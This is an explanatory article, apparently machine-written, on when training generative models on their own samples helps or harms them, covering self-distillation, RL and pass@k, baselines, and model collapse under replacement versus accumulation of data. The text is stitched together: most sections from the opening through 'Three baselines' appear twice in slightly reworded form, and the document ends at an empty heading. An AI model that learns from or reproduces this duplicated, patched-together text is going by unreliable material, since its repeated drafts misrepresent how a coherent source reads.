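# When learning from one's own generated samples helps a learner and when it degrades it

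## Learners that train on what they generate

A generative model learns a probability distribution over some kind of data, such as sentences, images or game moves, and can produce new items from it. Most are first trained on real data, which comes from the world or from people. Engineers can also train a model on its own samples, which are data that the model or an earlier version of it generated. One cycle of generating samples and training on them is called a round.

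Training on self-generated samples has improved some language models and degraded others. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on the solutions without checking whether they were correct. Its success rate on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did use a check, rewarding an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family for maths answers that agreed with the majority of its own attempts, but in all three runs the model ended up repeating itself endlessly. The same method can also have very different effects on different models. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that self-training on logic puzzles raised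 a 1-billion-parameter model's score only from 7.8% to 8.4%, but improved a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 31% relative to its starting score. Many rounds of training without real data can cause collapse, a lasting loss of quality or diversity.

Knowing that a learner trains on its own output is therefore not enough to predict the result. The result also depends on the aim of the training, whether real data is present, what selects the samples, and the number of rounds.

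### Basic terms

Sampling from a model means drawing an item at random according to the model's probabilities. A language model samples one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 as the next token and "a" a probability of 0.2. Temperature, written T, controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. The sampler raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The probability of "Paris" rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

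Training by maximum likelihood means choosing the model's parameters to make the training data as probable as possible. If a coin landed heads seven times in ten, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability of heads is 0.7. Training a language model applies the same principle to billions of parameters instead of one, adjusting them to raise the probability of each next token in the training text.

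KL divergence measures how far one distribution, Q, is from another, P. It is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero only when P and Q are equal. The order of the two distributions matters. If P is a fair coin and Q is a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.51 in natural-log units, but swapping P and Q gives 0.37. Given plenty of data, maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the data to the model.

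If a model trains by maximum likelihood on infinitely many of its own unaltered samples, it stays unchanged, because the distribution closest to the data is the one it already has. Any effect, good or bad, has to come from a departure from these conditions. The sample may be small. For example, a fair-coin model that trains on ten of its own flips can easily end up with a 0.7 probability of heads. The sampling temperature may also differ from 1, other data may enter the mix, or a filter may discard some of the samples. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores samples, and it is external if its judgement does not come from the learner.

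In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. For example, a model might attempt a maths problem sixteen times, with each attempt receiving a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

Much of the evidence on language models uses a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem with a 1% success rate has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@100 of 0.63. Researchers usually estimate pass@k by drawing more than k samples and calculating the fraction of all sets of k answers that include a correct one. Suppose two answers out of ten are correct and k is 3. Of the 120 possible sets of three answers,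 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 64/120, or 0.53. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

### Five practices

Generative replay is used only to keep a network from forgetting earlier tasks as it learns new ones. While the network trains on a new task, a generative model produces examples of the earlier tasks, which are often used without filtering.

In self-distillation, a model trains on the outputs or predicted probabilities of a model of the same kind, usually itself. Sometimes only the sampling settings determine which samples the model trains on, and the aim is to do the same task better.

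Expert iteration uses search or repeated sampling to generate many candidate answers, then selects the better ones with a check or the search's own scores. The model then trains to give those answers directly, and the next round starts from the improved model.

In self-play, a learner generates games by supplying its own opponents, or generates problems and tries to solve them. A program that checks answers or the rules of the game usually determine which attempts succeeded. The aim is to raise the learner's skill above its present level.

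In hippocampal replay, cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, become active during rest or sleep in sequences that resemble past or possible experience. Neuroscientists have proposed that replay stabilises memories or prepares decisions by training other brain areas. They are still working out what determines which sequences are replayed.

The names are a poor guide to these differences. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that the field's terms "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" conflate quite different ambitions. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) apply "self" to any automated loop, even one that includes a separate verifier or teacher model.

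### Four meanings of "helps"

The smallest benefit is retention, which means the learner can still do what it could do before. If a network learns to read digits and then letters, replay has worked if the network still reads digits as well as it did before, even though it hasn't improved at them.

Training on its own samples might also improve a learner's estimation, which means bringing it closer to a fixed target, usually the distribution behind the real data. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the model estimates 70%, a procedure that moves the estimate to 65% has improved it. The natural measures are KL divergence from the true distribution, when it is known, and error on held-out real data.

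Training on its own samples can make a learner more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), self-training raised a model's single-attempt accuracy on 5,000 chemical reactions from 28.7% to 41.6%. The share of reactions it got right at least once in nine attempts rose much less, from 63.8% to 67.9%. Most of the gain came from the model more consistently giving correct answers it could already produce. This is commonly called sharpening, which means moving probability towards outputs the model already favours or rates highly.

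Reach, meaning an ability the learner did not have before, is the most ambitious of the four and the hardest to establish, because the evidence that the learner lacked the ability depends on how many times the experimenter tried. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that fails 128 times in a row may still have a success rate as high as 2.3% (the upper 95% confidence bound). Any claim about reach therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

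The evidence is mixed on whether RL lets a model solve problems that its starting model can't solve in a given number of attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared twenty RL-trained models with their starting models and split each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right once finished, and reach, defined by problems on which the other model finished eight attempts and got all eight wrong. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and maths sets. *AuXSpec* (2026), on writing formal specifications for programs, is a counterexample. After 256 attempts per problem, the RL model had solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and the starting model solved one that the RL model didn't. The starting model still gained 2.7 points from the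 last doubling of attempts, so it might solve some of those 33 with more attempts, but it is hard to explain so wide a gap by reliability alone. The starting point may partly explain the mixed results. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the base model. When it followed supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, it raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

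That last result shows that a single training run can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B one time in twenty. Its average pass@1 is 0.275, and its average pass@100 is almost 1. If training raises its success rate on A to 0.9 but lowers its rate on B to zero, average pass@1 rises to 0.45 and average pass@100 falls to 0.5.

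*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to this pattern in real models. RL-trained models led at small k, but their starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. The best-controlled example is in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026). It compared DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by RL on maths, with its starting model on 1,060 competition problems, giving each model 128 attempts per problem. DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead at pass@1 and 2.0 points behind at pass@128. A confidence band that covers all values of k at once shows it behind from k = 61 onwards.

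The loss came from a few problems. The starting model solved 33 problems at least once that DeepScaleR never solved, and the reverse was true of 12. On the 33, DeepScaleR usually finished its reasoning but gave a wrong answer, very often the same one each time. These results fit an explanation in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) that the starting model's correct answers to some problems are so rare that the small groups of attempts used in training seldom include one, and the model then stops producing them as it trains.

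It is still unclear how general the loss is. In Chen Yang's study, two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically significant loss. Yang also re-tested four of the model pairs that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves visibly crossed in all four, but three of the crossings were compatible with noise, and the fourth was barely statistically significant, and only before correcting for multiple tests.

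### Three baselines

Whether a learner seems to have improved by training on its own samples can depend on what it is compared with. The obvious baseline is the same model before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on RL for language models and found that most had reported too low a score for this baseline. One of the seven reported that training with random rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points from about 49%. A separate standardised evaluation had put the same untrained model at 64.3%, so about 15 points of the gain could come from underestimating the starting score. A reader of the forum version, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that a better test set-up might raise the trained model's score by just as much. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu agreed that re-testing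 both models would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew the trained models were not public. The objection seems logically right to me, and it leaves the reported gain unproven rather than refuted.

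## Learners that train on what they generate

A generative model learns a probability distribution over some kind of data, such as sentences, images or moves in a game, and can produce new samples from it. Most models start by training on real data, which comes from the world or from people. Engineers can also train a model on its own samples, meaning data that the model or an earlier version of it generated. One cycle of generating samples and training on them is called a round.

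Learners that train on what they generate have had mixed results. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter language model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained the model on the solutions without checking whether they were correct. Its success rate on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked the maths answers of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, rewarding those that agreed with the majority of its own attempts. In all three runs of one such experiment, the model ended up repeating itself endlessly. The same method can also affect two models very differently. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), self-training on logic puzzles raised a 1-billion-parameter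 model's score only slightly, from 7.8% to 8.4%, but raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 31% relative to its starting score. Many rounds of self-training without real data can cause collapse, a lasting loss of quality or diversity.

Whether a learner improves or degrades when it trains on its own output therefore depends on the aim of the training, whether it includes real data, how the samples are selected, and the number of rounds.

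### Basic terms

Sampling from a model means drawing one item at random according to the model's probabilities. A language model samples one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 as the next token and "a" a probability of 0.2, sampling yields "Paris" four times in five. A setting called temperature, T, controls how varied the draws are. The sampler raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.94, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.67. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

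Training by maximum likelihood means choosing the model's parameters to make the training data as probable as possible. A coin has one parameter, its probability of heads, and if it lands heads seven times in ten, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.7. A language model has billions of parameters, which training adjusts to raise the probability of each next token in the training text.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution, Q, is from another, P. It is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping P and Q can change the result. If P is a fair coin and Q is a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.51 in natural-log units, but it is 0.37 with the two swapped. Given plenty of data, maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the KL divergence with the data distribution as P and the model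 as Q.

If the training data come unaltered from the model itself, the model's current distribution is already the closest one to the data, so maximum-likelihood training on infinitely many samples would leave it unchanged. Any effect, good or bad, must come from a departure from these conditions. The sample may be small. For example, a model of a fair coin that trains on ten of its own flips can easily end up giving heads a probability of 0.7. The sampling temperature may also differ from 1, other data may be mixed in, or a filter may discard some of the samples. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores samples, and it is external if its judgement does not come from the learner.

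In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. For example, a maths model might attempt a problem sixteen times and receive a reward of 1 for each attempt whose final answer matches the answer key and 0 for the others.

Much of the evidence on language models uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem with a 1% success rate has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@100 of 0.63. Researchers usually estimate pass@k by drawing more than k samples and counting the correct ones. If two of ten answers are correct and k is 3, 56 of the 120 ways to pick three answers include no correct one, so the estimate is 64/120, or 0.53.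 A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

### Five practices

Generative replay is for networks that learn tasks one after another and would otherwise forget the early ones. While the network trains on a new task, a generative model supplies examples of the earlier tasks. These examples are often unfiltered and serve only to preserve abilities the network already had. In self-distillation, a model trains on the outputs or predicted probabilities of a model of the same kind, usually itself, to get better at the same task. Sometimes the samples are selected only through the sampling settings.

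In expert iteration, a model generates many candidate answers through search or repeated sampling, and the better ones are selected by a check or by the search's own scores. The model then trains to give those answers directly, and the next round starts from the improved model. In self-play, a learner aims to exceed its present skill by playing against versions of itself or by setting its own problems and trying to solve them. The rules of the game or a program that checks answers usually determine which attempts succeeded.

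In hippocampal replay, cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, become active during rest or sleep in sequences that resemble past or possible experience. Neuroscientists have proposed that these sequences train other brain areas, to stabilise memories or prepare decisions, and are still working out what determines which sequences occur.

The names of these methods are a poor guide to how they differ. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that the field's terms "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-play" conflate quite different ambitions. The word "self" also doesn't mean that the learner works alone, since Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, apply it to automated loops that include a separate verifier or a teacher model.

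### Four meanings of "helps"

The most modest kind of help is retention, which means the learner can still do what it could do before. When a network learns to read digits and then letters, replay helps if it keeps the network as good at digits as it was before, even without improving it.

A learner's own samples might also improve estimation, which means bringing the learner closer to a fixed target, usually the distribution behind the real data. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the model's estimate is 70%, a procedure that moves the estimate to 65% has improved estimation. The natural measures are KL divergence from the true distribution, when that distribution is known, and error on real data not used in training.

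Self-training can make a learner more reliable at giving answers it could already find some of the time. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), self-training raised a model's single-attempt accuracy on 5,000 chemical reactions from 28.7% to 41.6%. The share of reactions it got right at least once in nine attempts rose much less, from 63.8% to 67.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from the model more consistently giving correct answers that it could already produce. This is commonly called sharpening, which means moving probability towards outputs the model already favours or rates highly.

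Reach, the most ambitious of the four, means that the learner acquires an ability it did not have. It is also the hardest to establish, because the evidence that the learner lacked the ability depends on how many times the experimenter tried. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that fails 128 times in a row may still have a success rate as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence bound). Any claim about reach therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

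The evidence on RL is mixed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared twenty RL-trained models with the models they started from and split each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right once finished, and reach. Reach is the RL model's success on problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got all eight wrong, minus the starting model's success on problems where the RL model finished eight attempts and got all eight wrong. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and maths sets.

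*AuXSpec* (2026), on writing formal specifications for programs, is a counterexample. After 256 attempts per problem, the RL model had solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model still gained 2.7 points the last time the number of attempts doubled, so it might solve some of those 33 with more attempts, but better reliability on problems it could already solve is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The point at which RL began may partly explain the result. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from the base model. When it followed supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples), it raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

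A single training run can thus make a model more likely to succeed on any one attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. For example, a hypothetical model might solve problem A 50% of the time and problem B 5% of the time, which gives it an average pass@1 of 0.275 and an average pass@100 of almost 1. If training raises its success rate to 90% on A but lowers it to zero on B, average pass@1 rises to 0.45 and average pass@100 falls to 0.5.

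*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to this pattern in real models. RL-trained models led at small k, but their starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) provides a carefully controlled example. Yang gave DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL on maths, and its starting model 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems. DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead at pass@1 and 2.0 points behind at pass@128. A confidence band that covers all values of k at once puts it behind from k = 61 onwards.

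The loss came from a few problems. The starting model solved 33 problems at least once that DeepScaleR never solved, while DeepScaleR solved 12 that the starting model never did. On those 33, DeepScaleR nearly always finished its reasoning, and more than half of its attempts gave the same wrong answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation that fits: the starting model's correct answers to some problems are so rare that the small groups of attempts used in training seldom include one, and the model then loses them during training.

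It is still unclear how general the loss is. In Chen Yang's study, two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss. Yang also retested four of the model pairs that Yue and colleagues used. The curves visibly crossed in all four, but three of the crossings failed the statistical tests, and the fourth passed only narrowly, before a correction for multiple tests.

### Three baselines

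How much a learner appears to improve by training on its own samples can depend on the baseline, and the obvious baseline is the same model before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on RL for language models and found that most reported too low a score for this starting model. One of the seven reported that training with random rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points from about 49%. A separate standardised evaluation had scored the same untrained model at 64.3%, so about 15 points of the gain could come from under-measuring the starting model. A reader of the forum version, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that a better test set-up might raise the trained model's score by just as much. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu agreed that re-testing everything would be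 ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models were not public. The reported gain is therefore unproven, though it has not been refuted.

Even a correct baseline is noisy. Xu and colleagues gave an untrained model the same test twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time. In the second test, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics contest, that it had never solved in the first. If the model had been trained between the tests, those seven solutions could have been mistaken for new abilities.

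The second baseline is the untrained model with better sampling settings. The length limit alone can account for much of a gain, because an attempt cut off by the limit counts as wrong. On a mixed set of 1,000 problems, Chen Yang found that DeepScaleR beat its starting model at pass@1 by 19.1 points with a limit of 8,000 tokens and by 7.6 points with a limit of 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, 31% of the starting model's attempts were cut off. Temperature mattered much less for the coding model of Zhang, Bai and colleagues. The untrained model scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures they tried, so tuning the temperature could explain about one point of the 12.9 that training added.

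Better sampling methods make the starting model a stronger baseline for judging training. Temperature acts on one token at a time, whereas power sampling favours whole answers in proportion to a power of the probability the model gives them. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), power sampling brought a model without RL training level with RL on single attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains. Power sampling added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500, leaving the model 8 to 12 points short of RL, and gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems, where RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the model without RL training to begin every AIME answer with "Alright", the RL model's habitual opening, raised its score to 13.2%. On the chemical reactions, a vote over nine answers from the starting model scored 46.1%, compared with 41.6% for one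 answer from the self-trained model. The vote takes nine times as much computation on every question, so the main benefit of self-training there was to reduce the computation needed to use the model.

The remaining baseline is a model trained on equally many real examples. The numbers should be equal because generated data are easy to produce, so a learner may be given far more of them than real examples. In *Real-Fake* (2023), image classifiers trained on synthetic images outperformed those trained on real ones only when the synthetic set was 2.5 times as large for one small benchmark and 6.5 times as large for another. The choice of real data also matters. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared synthetic images with relevant real ones retrieved from the image generator's own training data, and found that training on the real ones produced better classifiers. In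 both papers, one model generated the images and a different one learned from them, so the results are more useful as examples of how to run the comparison than as evidence of how well a model learns from its own samples.

Chen Yang compared RL on a model's own attempts with ordinary training on reference solutions, using a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. RL raised pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, by 23 points, and training on reference solutions raised it by 12. The order reversed when the models were allowed many attempts per problem. All four RL variants fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems out of 3,000. The model trained on reference solutions stayed ahead of the starting model throughout. The RL deficit is small, and the drop below the starting model was statistically firm for only one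 of the four variants. The two methods also trained on different numbers of problems, since RL used 8,000 and only 1,405 had reference solutions.

Xu and colleagues did match the number of examples, at about 250 in the first round, although their outside examples came from a stronger model rather than from people. Training on the model's own majority-vote answers changed its accuracy on AIME problems by between −1.5 and +3.3 points across three runs. Training on the same number of answers from the stronger model raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points.

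## What happens over many rounds, with and without real data

When a model trains on a finite number of its own samples, each round shifts it a little at random. If the next round's samples all come from the shifted model, they contain nothing to correct the shift, so the errors build up. Two cases are simple enough to work out by hand.

### Two small cases of collapse

Suppose the model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with variance σ². In each round it generates n samples and is refit to them by maximum likelihood, which sets the new mean to the samples' average and the new variance to their average squared distance from that average. The samples' expected squared distance from the old mean is σ². Their average differs from the old mean by an expected squared distance of σ²/n, and measuring from their average instead of the old mean removes that amount. The expected new variance is therefore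 σ²(1 − 1/n), and after t rounds it is σ²(1 − 1/n)^t. With n = 100, the model loses 1% of its variance per round on average and has about 37% left after 100 rounds, compared with about 90% when n = 1,000.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the model still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and the product of many such factors is usually less than one. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original value. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), the expected logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/n per round. With n = 100, a typical run therefore has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds with the correction and about 13% without it. A few runs with unusually large variances keep the average higher. *Improving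 Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) likewise reports that removing the bias slows collapse.

The mean also drifts, moving in each round by a random amount whose variance is the model's current variance divided by n. Under maximum likelihood, the expected squared movements over all rounds add up to σ². The model therefore shrinks towards a single point whose root-mean-square distance from the original mean equals the original standard deviation.

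The other case is a rare event. An event with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A model that estimates probabilities by counting will then give the event a probability of zero, so it can't appear in any later sample. If the event does appear, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next round. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such a model every outcome except one eventually disappears. The chance that a particular outcome is the one that remains equals its original probability, so an event that starts at 1% disappears in 99% of runs and becomes the only outcome in the other 1%. The chance that two samples from the model differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n per round on average, the same rate at which the Gaussian loses variance.

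Neural networks are more complicated than either case. A language model usually gives every token at least a tiny probability, and it can estimate the probability of an unfamiliar sentence from its resemblance to others. But it also makes errors unrelated to sample size. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a network may be unable to represent the true distribution, just as a single Gaussian cannot represent data with two peaks, and that the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Such errors can give probability to outputs that never occur in real data, so a network can gradually start producing nonsense as well as lose variety.

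### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues made collapse widely known with experiments on models that were small even at the time. They took OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the result. Each generated dataset was as large as the original, and they ran the experiment five times.

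Without any original data, later models got worse but still retained part of what they had learned. The article describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the curve in an earlier version of the article as rising, then falling back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model. That fits a rise from 20 to 28 better. The deterioration was more visible in the text. The model from the ninth round, given a passage about medieval church towers, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

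In a version that kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. That version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the real data. Neither version tests plain sampling, because the models generated text by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. The training data therefore favoured probable text even before any finite-sample error. Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced.

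In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments on images. They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces. They also trained a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, on 60,000 handwritten digits. From the second round onwards, they trained each new model from scratch on generated images, using as many as there had been real ones. The quality and diversity of the images fell. Faint cross-hatching on the faces grew stronger with each round, and by the tenth round the digits were illegible.

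Many image generators have a setting that makes samples more typical but less varied. When Alemohammad and colleagues used it, the generated digits stayed legible, but their diversity fell faster than it did without the setting, until the model was producing much the same ten digits over and over. They also tried keeping all the real photographs of faces and adding a growing pool of generated ones. The generated faces still got worse, though more slowly, and the researchers concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline.

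### Replacing old data or accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) later disputed that conclusion in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which compared two ways of handling the data. Under replacement, each model trains only on samples from the model before it. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original real data and samples from every earlier round.

Estimating a single average shows why the two behave differently. Suppose every batch has T measurements, and batch i introduces a random error e_i with variance σ²/T. Under replacement, the new estimate is the average of the new batch, which equals the old estimate plus e_i. After n rounds the errors have added up, and their total variance is n times σ²/T. Under accumulation, the new batch is only one of i equal batches, and the others still average to the old estimate, so the new estimate is the old one plus e_i/i.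 The total variance is then (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) times σ²/T, and the sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression, extending a result that Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had obtained for replacement. With d input variables, T data points per round and noise variance σ², the first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). For the nth model, replacement multiplies this error by n, and accumulation multiplies it by the sum of 1/i² from i = 1 to n. They also analysed an intermediate method in which the data come only from the latest model but the dataset grows as fast as under accumulation. Its error grows with the sum of 1/i over the same range, which has no upper limit as n increases but grows very slowly.

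| Rounds, counting the fit to real data as the first | Replacement | Growing set from the latest model only | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

Much of the advantage over ten rounds therefore comes from having more data, but the error stays bounded only when the old data are kept. It then stays bounded even as the share of real data shrinks. After 1,000 rounds, real data make up 0.1% of the dataset, and the error is only 64% above that of the first model. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, similarly proves that collapse occurs in regression and Gaussian models unless the data grow fast enough or stay in the training set.

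Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories count as real data here only because the learner did not generate them. A 9-million-parameter model began with a test loss (log perplexity) of 1.82. Under replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth round and 2.91 by the tenth. When the training set grew each round but came only from the latest model, the loss reached 2.18 by the fourth round. Under accumulation, it fell to 1.74.

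That fall could come from extra training rather than from anything the generated stories taught the model, because the accumulating models had larger datasets and so trained for more steps. A smaller version of the experiment helps to separate the two effects. A model that made one pass over a fifth of the stories had a loss of 2.56, and four rounds of accumulation reduced it to 2.28. Three passes over the same real stories, with no generated ones, gave a lower loss of 1.99 and took fewer training steps.

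Accumulation protected some kinds of models better than others. With accumulation, a diffusion model of molecular shapes kept a roughly constant loss over eight rounds. A variational autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) trained on faces eventually produced only a single type of face under replacement. Accumulation prevented this, but the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses became rare.

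Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that the ceiling holds beyond linear regression, for a broad family of standard statistical models that includes logistic regression. Accumulating data always leaves an estimate at least as accurate as one made from 61% of the original real data, whereas ten rounds of replacing the data leave an estimate only as accurate as one made from 10%. The proof assumes that the model has the right form to represent the truth and that its errors average out in large samples. It also lets the dataset grow very large while the number of rounds stays fixed, so it does not show what happens over thousands of rounds on a small dataset.

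With accumulation, the tenth model has to train on ten times as much data as the first. To avoid this growth, one can store everything but train each model on a random subset of fixed size. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan et al., 2025) found that test loss then worsened slowly instead of exploding. Dey and Donoho simulated the same method for 100 rounds and found that the error seemed to level off above the accumulation ceiling, though they could not tell whether it had stopped growing. For a plain average, the arithmetic above gives a limit of about 2.9 times the first model's error. This is higher than the accumulation ceiling because each round adds the error of choosing a subset to the error of generating new samples.

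### When the samples are biased

The π²/6 ceiling depends on the errors being random, so that they partly cancel. Suppose every generated batch is off by the same amount, b, in the same direction. Under accumulation, round i then moves the estimate by b/i, and the total error grows without limit, though far more slowly than under replacement. It reaches about 1.9b after ten rounds and 8.1b after 5,000, where replacement would give 9b and 4,999b.

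Sampling at a temperature below 1 introduces this kind of bias, towards what is already probable. If a model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.6, sampling at T = 0.7 raises this to 0.64. Ten rounds of replacement at that temperature raise it to 0.999999, even with unlimited samples.

*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) tested accumulation under these conditions. The first experiment used 20,000 real observations from a ten-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. In each round, a small network generated 5,000 new observations at temperature T = 0.7, added them to the dataset and trained on all of it. Over 5,000 rounds, the network's transitions drifted towards a fixed, repeating cycle. A language model trained on three novels showed the same dependence on temperature. With accumulation,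 its loss rose by 0.0087 per round at T = 0.7 and by less than 0.0001 at T = 1.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues had found no such harm when they accumulated stories sampled at T = 0.3, where the loss after four rounds was 1.75. The two results are compatible, because a drift this slow would be hard to notice in four rounds. But the optimistic theory doesn't cover sampling at temperatures other than T = 1, and people seldom use language models at exactly T = 1.

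Dreaming Learning, the remedy that Benati and colleagues tested, also uses the model's own samples. Alongside ordinary training, the model generates samples at a temperature above 1 and trains on them, with a weight α that sets how much they count. These samples are more varied, which keeps improbable transitions from disappearing. On the Markov chain, a dreaming temperature of 1.5 and α = 0.8 stopped the drift and reduced the final KL divergence from the true long-run distribution of states by more than a factor of 100. The method also kept the loss flat for the model trained on novels.

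Dreaming worked less well for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. After 15 rounds at T = 0.8, perplexity was about 980 with dreaming and 1,960 without it, so both models were very poor. Dreaming also roughly doubles the computation needed for generation at each step, and its two settings need tuning for each case. Even where it stopped the drift, the learned chain forgot its current state faster than the true one. The high-temperature samples encourage variety in general but give no information about which rare transitions are real.

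### Disagreements over the word

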